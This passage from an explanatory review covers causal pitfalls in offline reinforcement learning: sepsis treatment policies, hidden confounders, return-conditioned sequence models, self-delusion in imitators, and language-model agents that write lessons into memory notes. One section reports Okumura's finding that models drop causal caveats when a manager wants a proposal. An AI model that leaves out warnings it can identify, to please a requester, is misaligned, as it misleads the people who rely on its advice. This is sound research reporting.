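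Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreeing that four-hour time steps were coarse. They explained that the no-drug policy scored well because its evaluation used only patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended more vasopressor than the doctors had given. They also objected to an example in which Jeter and colleagues' own version of the system left a patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours, because that version was a different model trained on far fewer patients and a single case is weak evidence.

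The vasopressor point is a good argument against one particular bias. But the reply also accepts that the evaluation gave a high score to a policy that would have been disastrous, so the AI Clinician's high score is weak evidence that it would save lives. Long records are another problem, and the average patient's had about 14 steps. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of matching a policy at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would be treated as it recommends at all 14, so a few patients could largely determine the estimate.

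Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to direct treatment. Their group later planned to run it in real time in intensive care. The study's registration, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists 64 planned participants and an observational design, so the study would not randomly assign patients to receive the system's advice.

### Newer treatment policies

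Recent studies use more hospitals, shorter time steps and more thorough checks for hidden confounding. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) developed a rule for when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine, another vasopressor. They trained the rule on 3,608 patients and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of these patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who did. When care matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval, 9% to 27% lower), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

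They then calculated the E-value, which is how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain this result, and got 1.46. Patients with the hidden factor would have to be about 1.46 times as likely to receive matching care, and patients without it about 1.46 times as likely to die. That is a low threshold in intensive care, where the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors removed or drained it.

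Other checks gave mixed results. Care that matched the policy shouldn't affect whether a death falls in an odd or even time block, and the researchers found no clear association between the two. This is reassuring, but the check could miss a hidden difference in how sick the patients were. The association between matching care and survival was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight.

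*When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes a pattern that fits confounding by indication. Patients died more often if they started vasopressin when their norepinephrine dose was higher or when their lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, was higher. Rimawi attributes this to how sick they were rather than to the exact timing of the drug. If doctors reserve vasopressin for patients who are getting worse, late treatment will look harmful and early treatment beneficial even if timing has no effect.

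An earlier randomised trial also weakly supports the rule. Vasopressin seemed to help more when shock was less severe, though the difference could have been due to chance. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it. In *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah likewise told CHEST Physician that their study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

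The same doubt applies to milder diseases. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026) presents a learned policy for prescribing herbal medicine to people with a chronic bowel disease. Patients whose care matched the policy were more likely to stay well, but the researchers caution that better care in general may explain the difference.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) found that policies with one-hour and two-hour time steps performed best overall. But any fixed step can cause problems if real decisions come at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulated trial, found that policies trained on evenly spaced data adapted poorly to unpredictable intervals. An evaluation on records with the same even spacing could not detect this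 weakness.

### Events that would have happened anyway

A log also contains events that nobody's actions affected. Suppose a delivery robot's log has 50 runs, each with different people and birds in the background. A flexible network may link the background of the most successful run with a high return. An exploring robot would probably meet the same background again on a bad run and correct the mistake, but a learner with a fixed log can't collect another run.

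Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, tried to remove such events before learning a policy. They divide the state into a part *s* that the agent's actions affect and a background *e* that changes by itself:

P(next s, next e given s, e, a) = P(next s given s, a) × P(next e given e)

They also assume that the reward depends only on *s* and the action. To find *s*, they train a network to predict the agent's action at one observation from that observation and another some steps later. A robot's later position helps show which way it turned, but a passing bird's position doesn't, so the network can discard information about the bird without making its predictions worse. They then use a standard offline method to learn a policy from the remaining features.

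The observations need to be some time apart because the network can take a shortcut when they are adjacent. If each observation displays the agent's previous action, for example with a brake indicator, the network can read the action from the next observation and ignore everything else. A longer gap prevents this unless the display keeps a history of several actions.

Islam and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with a different video behind the agent in each run, with an irrelevant picture beside it, and with nine agents on screen, only one of which responded to the actions. It outperformed the existing methods they compared it with. In a separate grid world, the network tracked not only the agent's position but also a block that the agent could push or pull.

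The method assumes that the recorded decision-maker ignored the background. If a driver slowed down to read billboards, the billboards would help predict the driver's actions, so the network would keep information about them.

The assumption about reward is harder to satisfy outside these tests, because an agent may need to respond to things it can't control. A car can't change a traffic light but has to obey it, and the dog in Ashton's experiment couldn't change the weather but needed to know it to decide whether to wear a coat. If the dog's recorded actions had been random, the weather would not have helped to predict them, and the network could have discarded it. If a network trained on a medical log discarded a patient's age or initial severity, a recorded reason for treatment could become a hidden confounder.

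### When the log leaves out the reason

If a confounder is missing from the log, a learner can still calculate a range of possible answers. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods in which the researcher sets a limit on how strongly hidden factors could affect the relationship between treatment and outcome. The estimate is fairly trustworthy despite the confounding if the range is narrow, but the researcher needs better data if it is wide.

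A simple version of the method can be applied to the pooled record from the invented hospital. The untreated half of the patients had a death rate of 18%. Suppose the treated half would have died at between half and twice that rate without the drug. The overall death rate if no one were treated would then be between 13.5% and 27%. The same limit gives a range of 24.75% to 49.5% if everyone receives the drug. The true rates, 30% without the drug and 22.5% with it, fall outside these ranges because the assumed limit was too strict. With a factor of three instead of two, the ranges are 12% to 36% and 22% to 66%. Both now contain the true rates, but they overlap too much to show which policy is better. The method therefore needs a believable limit on the hidden confounding, which can't be determined from the log alone.

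A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about a hidden one. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a dosing experiment in which doctors responded to a patient's sensitivity to a drug, but the log contained only a variable correlated with that sensitivity. A policy that used this proxy did better than a standard one, and the difference grew as the confounding became stronger.

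An imperfect proxy may remove only part of the bias. Suppose a nurse's note at the invented hospital classifies 80% of severe and mild cases correctly. Adjusting for the note gives an estimated death rate of about 30% with the drug and 21% without it. The drug still looks harmful, although the false difference has fallen from 15 points to 9.

Proximal causal inference can correct for this by combining proxies. It typically needs one proxy that has no direct effect on the outcome and another that the treatment doesn't affect. The two together must also carry enough information about the hidden variable. Researchers can't fully confirm any of these conditions from the log, so they have to rely on knowledge of how the data arose.

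The past decision-maker's choice can reveal something about the hidden reason behind it. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2026) proposes a "super-policy" that takes the doctor's intended action as an input when choosing its own, and uses proximal methods to learn it from confounded logs. In the paper's toy example, the best action depends on a recorded fact and a hidden one, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The doctor sees the hidden fact and always acts on it, but makes poor use of the recorded one. The average reward is 0.6 for the doctor's policy, 0.4 for the best policy without the doctor's advice, and 1.0 for the super-policy. If the doctor's choice revealed nothing about the hidden fact, the super-policy's average would also be 0.4.

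Wang and colleagues prove that the ideal super-policy never does worse than either the doctor or the best policy that doesn't use the doctor's recommendation. This holds in practice only if doctors keep recommending an action at every decision and choose the same way as the doctors in the log. If doctors start to rely on the system and examine patients less closely, their recommendations will carry less information.

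A randomised trial works without anyone identifying the confounder, but patients must stay in the study, treatment in one group must not affect the other, and future patients must resemble those in the trial. The main obstacle can be the number of patients needed. A trial needs about 540 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the invented drug's true effect, a fall in deaths from 30% to 22.5%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 29%, it needs about 33,000 in each group.

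Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise care just to obtain unbiased training data. The case for a trial is stronger when doctors don't know which treatment is better, or when a mistake would do little harm. For example, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of a system that encourages physical activity.

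In a trial of a system that advises doctors, randomisation shows the effect of offering the advice. Some doctors will ignore it, perhaps most often for their sickest patients. If researchers then compare patients whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors didn't, the comparison can again be confounded by indication.

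## Why do models trained to predict sequences misread luck and their own actions?

The type of network that predicts text can also learn to predict robot movements or moves in a game. Developers write out each recorded run as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards, and train the model to predict each item from the ones before it. To act, the model samples an action from its predictions, carries it out, adds the resulting observation to the sequence and repeats. This method is simpler than most reinforcement learning, but it leads to two errors that even a perfect predictor would make. When given a good outcome to aim for, the model can copy actions that succeeded only by luck. It can also treat its own actions as evidence about facts it has never observed.

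### Asking for a high return

A model that predicts ordinary runs will behave in an ordinary way. Return conditioning is an attempt to get better behaviour from the same data. The developers label every run with its return and train the model to estimate

P(action given state and return)

Users enter the return (total reward) they want, and the model chooses an action that usually came before such a return in the training data. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (2021), which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. It receives the desired return along with recent states and actions. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just collected from the return still wanted.

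Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong in a game with a single move. The player can take a safe action, which always pays 1, or choose one of two gambles. The small gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, because its losses are much larger than its wins. The large gamble averages −5 and never pays exactly 1. The data come from a player who chose each action a third of the time:

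| Action | Average return | Chance of returning 1 | Share of all runs | Share of runs that returned 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | −5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Small gamble | −2.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the user asks for a return of 1, the model copies the last column. It takes the small gamble a third of the time, so its average return is

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

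although the safe action would always have delivered what the user wanted. Ten times as much data would only give a more precise estimate of the same fractions.

The runs that returned 1 include every win from the small gamble and none of its losses, so the gamble always wins in these runs. No policy could achieve that in the actual game. The gambling log leaves out nothing, unlike the invented hospital's log, so the error comes from selecting runs by an outcome that depends partly on chance.

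Requesting a higher return can make the result worse. If the user requests a return that only the large gamble can produce, the model takes that gamble every time and averages −5.

Paster and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks hid this problem. Most simulated robots and Atari games respond nearly the same way every time, so a sequence of actions that earned a high return once will earn it again.

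### Taking luck out of the target

A model can reliably reach a target only if the target carries no information about chance events. Paster and colleagues express this condition as

P(next state given history) = P(next state given history and target)

where the history contains every state and action so far. They prove that, with unlimited data and a memory of the whole history, a return-conditioned model reaches its target every time if this equation holds throughout the run, and not otherwise. For the small gamble, the chance of winning is 1/2 on the left side. On the right side it is 1, because every recorded run that took this gamble and returned 1 was a win. An earlier version of the theorem considered only the latest state and action, and Paster and colleagues corrected it after other researchers found a counterexample.

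The actual return fails this test, but the average return from a way of playing passes, because it doesn't depend on whether a particular gamble wins. Their method, ESPER, therefore labels runs with averages. It first trains a network to sort the runs into groups that help to predict the agent's actions but don't help a second network predict what the environment will do next. It then trains an ordinary return-conditioned model, using each group's average return as the label for its runs. In the gambling game, the groups could be the three actions, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1. Only the safe action now has the label 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 always takes it.

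Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, an offline method that makes cautious estimates of each action's expected return. The table gives the best average score each method reached, where the highest possible score is 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
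| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The opponent in Connect Four played perfectly, except that it had a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a strong player, and half came from a player who dropped every piece in the rightmost column, which won only when the opponent failed to block. A model that imitates winning games learns from both players, even though the first player in Connect Four can always force a win without luck. When a simpler network replaced the transformer, return conditioning scored only 0.24, while ESPER still scored 0.99.

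In the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random, and here the player won by creating a tile worth 128. The return-conditioned model performed no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them, while ESPER's results moved closer to the requested return with more data.

ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of how the environment behaves, and training two networks against each other can be sensitive to the settings. It can also group the same runs in several ways, some of which work better than others.

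### What imitating success improves

Language model developers use a related method on a large scale. They generate many answers, keep those that pass a check, and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats this and return conditioning as forms of one method, success conditioning. It proves that exact imitation of successful runs never makes a policy worse. The proof uses "worse" in a specific sense, so it need not contradict the gambling result.

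The quantity that improves is the probability of whatever event defines success. Suppose success in the gambling game means a return of exactly 1. The player who produced the data succeeded in

1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2

of all runs. A model that imitates the successful runs succeeds in

1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6

of its own. Its average return also rises, from −2.17 to −0.17. Russo's theorem compares the model with the player it learned from, and the model does better. Paster and colleagues compare it with the return the user requested, and it falls well short.

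Russo also shows what determines the size of the improvement. In a game with one move, the relative increase in the chance of success equals

(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / average success rate)²

which Russo calls the action-influence. In longer tasks, the relative increase from each state is at least this large. The three actions in the gambling game have success rates of 0, 1/2 and 1, which gives an action-influence of 2/3. The chance of success does rise by two thirds, from 1/2 to 5/6. When the actions hardly differ, imitation hardly changes anything. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the data contain both equally often, imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%.

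A higher chance of success doesn't guarantee a higher average return. Suppose success means a return that only the large gamble can produce. Imitation triples the chance of success, because the model takes this gamble every time instead of a third of the time, but the average return falls from −2.17 to −5.

To avoid this, Russo describes a definition of success that matches the average return. Developers rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then label each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. If returns in the gambling game run from −15 to 5, the large gamble is labeled a success 50% of the time, the small gamble 62.5% and the safe action 80%. A model that imitates the successes takes the safe action about 42% of the time and averages about −1.69. This improvement is much smaller than the one from conditioning on a return of 1.

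A stricter definition of success can therefore speed up learning, provided that the actions that meet it most often are also good on average. In Russo's example with 100 actions, one reliably returns about 0.9, and the others average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. Raising the minimum return that counts as a success helps at first, because it favours the reliable action. If the minimum is too high, it favours the erratic actions instead, and the new policy does worse than the old one.

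### Training on new successes

In the gambling game, new data from the improved model helps, but more data from the original player doesn't. If the model plays again and its developers retrain it on the runs that returned 1, it takes the small gamble a fifth of the time instead of a third. After another round, it does so a ninth of the time. Its average return rises from −0.17 to 0.30 and then to 0.61.

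In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) prove that this repetition eventually leads to a policy with the highest possible chance of success, provided that the first policy has some chance of taking each action in every state. Russo warns that progress could stall in practice because the method doesn't force the model to keep exploring.

Repetition also corrects an error that Douglas and colleagues illustrate with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and a first heart gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the player does next. Every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after a first diamond, because most pick a heart later. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model that imitates winners starts with a heart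 two thirds of the time.

But if this model starts with a diamond, it then picks two more and always wins. Its first choice is based on how random players would continue rather than how it would continue itself. Games played by the model provide the missing evidence that starting with a diamond leads to a win, because every such game succeeds.

Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on noughts and crosses, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. They trained a model on every possible game and then asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random. It averaged 0.71 points when it went first, and 0.83 after two rounds of further training on its own games.

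### The prize and the frog

The model in the card game misjudges its future actions, but a sequence model can also misread the actions it has already taken, even if nobody asks it for a particular return. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows where it is always opens that box. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show what the expert knew. Half of the records are "box 1, prize" and half are "box 2, prize".

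The model can predict the expert perfectly well. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 given expert opens box 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

and the model correctly predicts that the expert will find the prize.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about the arrangement, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, the calculation would have given the same probability for box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

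The model should treat its own choice as an intervention. The prize's location determined which box the expert opened, but it had no influence on the model's random pick. The pick therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged:

P(prize in box 1 given do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2

P(finding the prize given do(open box 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The model can still learn from the result of its action, even when its choice of action isn't evidence about the world. If it finds a frog in one box, the prize must be in the other.

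Return conditioning can involve the same mistake. The user chooses the target return, so it contains no information about where the prize is or how a gamble will turn out, but the model uses it as if it were an outcome that had already happened.

With a single choice, self-delusion only produces a bad prediction. Over repeated choices it also changes behaviour. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. The probability that lever 3 is the best was 1/5, and it should now fall to

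0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13

If the imitator treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, the probability instead becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

The lever looks better after a failure than it did before, so the imitator is more likely to pull it again.

In simulations by Ortega and colleagues, two of the three imitators that made this error settled on a wrong lever. One pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times and lever 1 was the best. In three more runs, the imitators treated their past actions as interventions, and they tried several levers before mostly choosing lever 1.

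The copycat driving policies also repeated their past actions, but enough varied recordings could in principle have corrected them. More varied recordings wouldn't fix the problem here, because the expert acts on information that the recordings never contain. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) makes the same distinction. It reports that imitators trained only on an expert's recordings repeated their previous actions. Imitators that also learned from their own runs could match the expert's average performance over time, as long as those runs revealed enough about the hidden information and the imitators could recover from early mistakes.

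### Training a model to discount its own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the expert is available throughout. At the start of each run, the expert learns the hidden facts and the model doesn't. Whenever the environment produces an observation, the model has to predict it, and its loss is

−log P(what actually happened)

This is the factual training signal. When it is time to act, the model assigns a probability to each action and samples one, which becomes part of the run. The expert then says what they would have done at that point, and the model's loss is

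−log P(what the expert would have done)

This signal is counterfactual because the expert's action isn't carried out. The model uses the signal to improve its probabilities, but only the model's own action enters the history.

In the box game, the model opens a box at random and finds the prize half the time, so the factual signal trains it to predict a probability of 1/2. With the slot machine, the expert's answers train the model to choose levers based on past payouts. The model chose its past pulls without knowing which lever was best, so those choices give it no extra help in predicting the expert's answers. Ortega and colleagues prove that this training leads the model to treat its past actions as interventions, if the network is flexible enough.

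Like DAgger, this procedure relies on an expert's answers during the learner's own runs. If unfamiliar situations are the only problem, the learner needs those answers less as it gets better at predicting the expert. If some facts are hidden from the learner, it still needs the expert's answers no matter how much recorded data it has.

Recordings can't replace the expert. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recording, but the model samples box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened after that choice. Another recording starts with box 2, but the prize was in box 2 that time. Joining the two would teach the model that its own choice always finds the prize, which is the original error.

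Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, developed a way to train an imitator without questioning the expert. The imitator first explores, and a network learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. The researchers then use this network to estimate the hidden fact in each expert recording, and train the imitator to act on such estimates. The method assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run and that the imitator can explore.

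Retraining on the model's own attempts also helps. Douglas and colleagues built a simulated padlock with 15 switches, ten with correct settings that never changed and five with correct settings that were random in each game. The model learned from experts who knew the full code, so it predicted success after its own guesses too. After they retrained the model on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, the gap between the predicted and true probabilities that the lock was open fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still had no information about the five random settings, so it found the right code about as often as before, in 17.1% of games compared with 16.3%.

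### When the error is small

Self-delusion disappears if the model's input includes everything the expert's choices depended on, such as a label showing which box holds the prize. The error is also small when observations soon reveal the hidden facts.

Vuorio and colleagues explain the size of the error by comparing how much evidence about the hidden fact comes from the environment's responses with how much comes from the actions themselves. The error is small if most of the evidence comes from the environment, and large if the expert acts very consistently on the hidden fact but the environment gives only noisy or occasional signs of it.

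Their example is a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. The drivers have heard the weather forecast and slow down when they expect ice, even if they can't see any. The car doesn't have the forecast, so if it happens to be driving fast, it may treat its own speed as evidence that the road isn't icy. It may get little evidence to the contrary until it has to brake or turn.

### Signs of self-delusion in language models

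Language models learn largely from text by people who knew things they didn't write down. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author have usually seen the paper, so in ordinary text the name would be good evidence of who wrote it. The model only guessed, but its guess can still make it more likely to repeat the name and add false details about Maxwell.

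Experiments have found behaviour that fits this explanation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, then asked again, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from another model. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the researchers hid its first answer, and in 13.1% when they showed it. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a model's own earlier answer contains no new information.

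The model was not simply copying its earlier answer. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its correct answers with wrong ones in an easier task, it changed them 74.5% of the time. When its first answer was hidden and the supposed adviser disagreed, its confidence fell about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Self-delusion could explain the extra confidence in a visible answer, but not this overreaction to disagreement.

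Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether models treat a mistake differently when it appears to come from someone else. They placed a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other trials, they also repeated the statement word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating it in at least one of these forms significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

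This shows that the apparent source of a statement affects how a model responds to it, but the effect on the final answer is less clear. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. The trials with an outside label also contained a second copy of the statement, which made it easier to notice. In a follow-up with one model, Chen and colleagues found that setting the statement apart without a label produced some of the increase, and adding the label produced more.

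Past mistakes can also lead to new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. They scored only whether the model made the latest addition correctly, so an old error in the total couldn't explain this result.

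Larger models handled long histories better, but were no better at handling errors in them. Some with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, yet their accuracy still fell as the proportion of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict text continue the pattern they see. In ordinary text, a page full of mistakes probably has a careless author, so more mistakes are likely to follow. The difficulty of each step also matters. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that only had to increase by one each time stayed accurate where this running sum failed.

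Thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested in this mode were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation, which would fit Douglas and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own actions reduces self-delusion. But the thinking models also worked out each new turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without this training, so the improvement may come partly from ignoring the history rather than interpreting it correctly.

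## Do language-model agents draw false causal lessons from what happened last?

The sequence models in the previous section misread their own actions within a single run. An agent built on a language model, which works by calling tools such as a web browser or a backup program, can also carry a mistake from one run to the next. Its network stays the same between runs, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Developers therefore have the model write notes about a finished run, store them in a file and insert them into its input before a later run. Reflexion (2023) stores the model's comments on its failed attempts. ReasoningBank (2025) prompts the model for up to three short lessons from each run, with different instructions for successful and failed runs.

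A model can make causal errors in three ways: it may misjudge a case described to it, act on a false belief, or write a false belief into its notes, where later sessions will read it. One error doesn't guarantee the others. A model that overestimates a drug's effect in a questionnaire may still pick the right tool, and a false note does no harm if the model ignores it.

Studies from 2026 have found examples of all three. Misjudgements are common, but the same models often correct them when someone asks about causes. Misleading notes change some models' choices but not others'. Agents also store false beliefs, but the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

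### Word order and time order

The clearest demonstration of the post hoc fallacy in a language model comes from Llama 2, a 2023 model that is now outdated. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave it extra training on 36,000 short texts about fictional events with names such as "event12". The texts reported which event came first but never what caused what. When the training sentences always named the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y", the model chose "X causes Y" for 92.59% of the test pairs. When the test used the wording "Y is caused by X", this fell to 1.85%. After training on sentences like "Y followed X", the two figures were 0% and 100%. The model had learned which name comes first in a sentence and nothing about time.

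Reversing the word order in as few as 10% of the sentences weakened this habit but revealed another, which was to infer that the earlier event had caused the later one. The model did this more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. Larger versions of Llama 2 made this error more often than smaller ones. The test pairs had a causal link in the hidden diagram behind the texts, so the mistake was to infer the link from time order alone. Adding explicit statements about which events did and didn't cause others made the model more likely to answer that two events had no causal link.

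Later models still depended to some extent on wording. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to break claims about climate change into chains of causes. They then asked whether each link also held in reverse, and the models answered yes for about half. Some of these answers were reasonable. For example, melting ice leads to warming, which melts more ice.

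Rewording the question gave clearer evidence of a fault. "Does A cause B?" and "Is B caused by A?" mean the same thing, so a model should give both the same answer. On two measures where 0 means full agreement, the models scored between 0.09 and 0.24 for links in their original direction and between 0.25 and 0.51 for reversed links.

### Seeing a link where the evidence is weak

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gave three models a test that psychologists use on people. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed 20 to 100 patients and showed whether each one had received a treatment and whether they had recovered. In every scenario, recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (total effectiveness). The average ratings were 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini, 40.5 for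 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Made-up medicines for made-up diseases scored no lower than real ones, so the models weren't simply relying on what they knew about the drugs.

The size of this illusion is hard to interpret. The correct answer, 0, is the bottom of the scale, so every error raises the average, and a model that avoids extreme numbers will appear to show the illusion. Carro and colleagues had no human group for comparison and didn't ask the models to reason step by step. All three models are also old now.

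In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.2, with 100 people on each of three tasks. In one task, participants learned 18 good and 8 bad things about members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad things about members of another, then chose a teammate from one of them. The ratio of good to bad was the same for both. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, and the models 15%. In a similar choice between two companies, the figures were 40% and 31%.

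Preferring the larger community isn't clearly a mistake, because a longer record is more trustworthy. A standard correction for small samples, which adds one good and one bad report to each record, puts the larger community slightly ahead, at 67.9% good reports to 66.7%. A variant of the task gives better evidence of an error, because the larger community had 16 good and 8 bad reports, and the same correction put the smaller one ahead. The four models in this variant still chose the smaller community only 22% to 35% of the time.

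The third task is closer to the post hoc fallacy. Participants read two stories in which one event might have led to another, such as a surge of emails before a decision about a promotion. They rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain. People's ratings averaged 4.34 and the models' averaged 5.37. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their ratings, but they were still 11% higher than people's.

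Mai and colleagues then changed the stories so that the supposed effect came first, and the ratings of four models fell to about 2.6. The ratings rose above 6.6 when there was direct evidence of a connection. The models therefore used time order correctly to reject an unlikely cause, but they had read too much into a sequence that merely allowed for a causal link. All these tests presented finished cases, so they don't measure how well a model can find a cause by intervening.

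### Caution that depends on the request

Whether a model mentions such doubts depends heavily on what the user asks for. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. In one, report-writing time fell by 40% after adoption, but other workflow improvements could have explained the drop. Okumura gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, the same figures with two different requests, one for an academic analysis of the causal relationships and one for management advice. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder.

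Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of academic analyses were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of management advice. In five of the six management scenarios, the manager wanted a proposal or help explaining one, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. The rest of the cautious advice came from the sixth scenario, in which the manager asked how to judge the matter. Okumura noticed this difference between scenarios only after the experiment, so it needs a separate test.

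Okumura also asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships". Afterwards, between 73.3% and 100% of responses were cautious, depending on the model. The models could evidently identify the problem but had not raised it in their first advice. However, the academic request had used the same phrase, so the original difference between academic and practical requests may come mainly from the mention of causes rather than the setting.

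The evidence has other weaknesses. All six scenarios concerned the same subject, the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded every response, including its own. Okumura independently graded 50 responses and agreed with Claude's grades on 90% of them. A model that leaves out a caveat also may not believe the causal claim, but a manager who follows its advice will make the same decision either way.

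After a failed run, the model is instructed by ReasoningBank's prompt to think about why the run failed and to prefer "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". The model is still supposed to write a lesson even if the failure was just bad luck and there is nothing to recover from.

### A lesson from bad luck

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether such lessons lead to worse decisions. The experiment used 256 synthetic worlds, each with a routine task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log recorded how each tool had performed over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of them and the worse tool in 50% to 70%. The tools cost the same, and the gap between their success rates was always too wide for one more result to reverse.

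Each trial had two stages. First, a model read a record of the previous run and wrote a lesson from it, using a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions. In that run, which Nakayashiki had scripted, the agent used either the better or the worse tool and then either succeeded or met a temporary error. In the second stage, a fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one note, then named the tool it would call first in the next run. The note was either the lesson from that run, a lesson written after the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact about the task, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki fixed and published the analysis plan before the main experiment, which produced 90,084 valid answers from 11 models.

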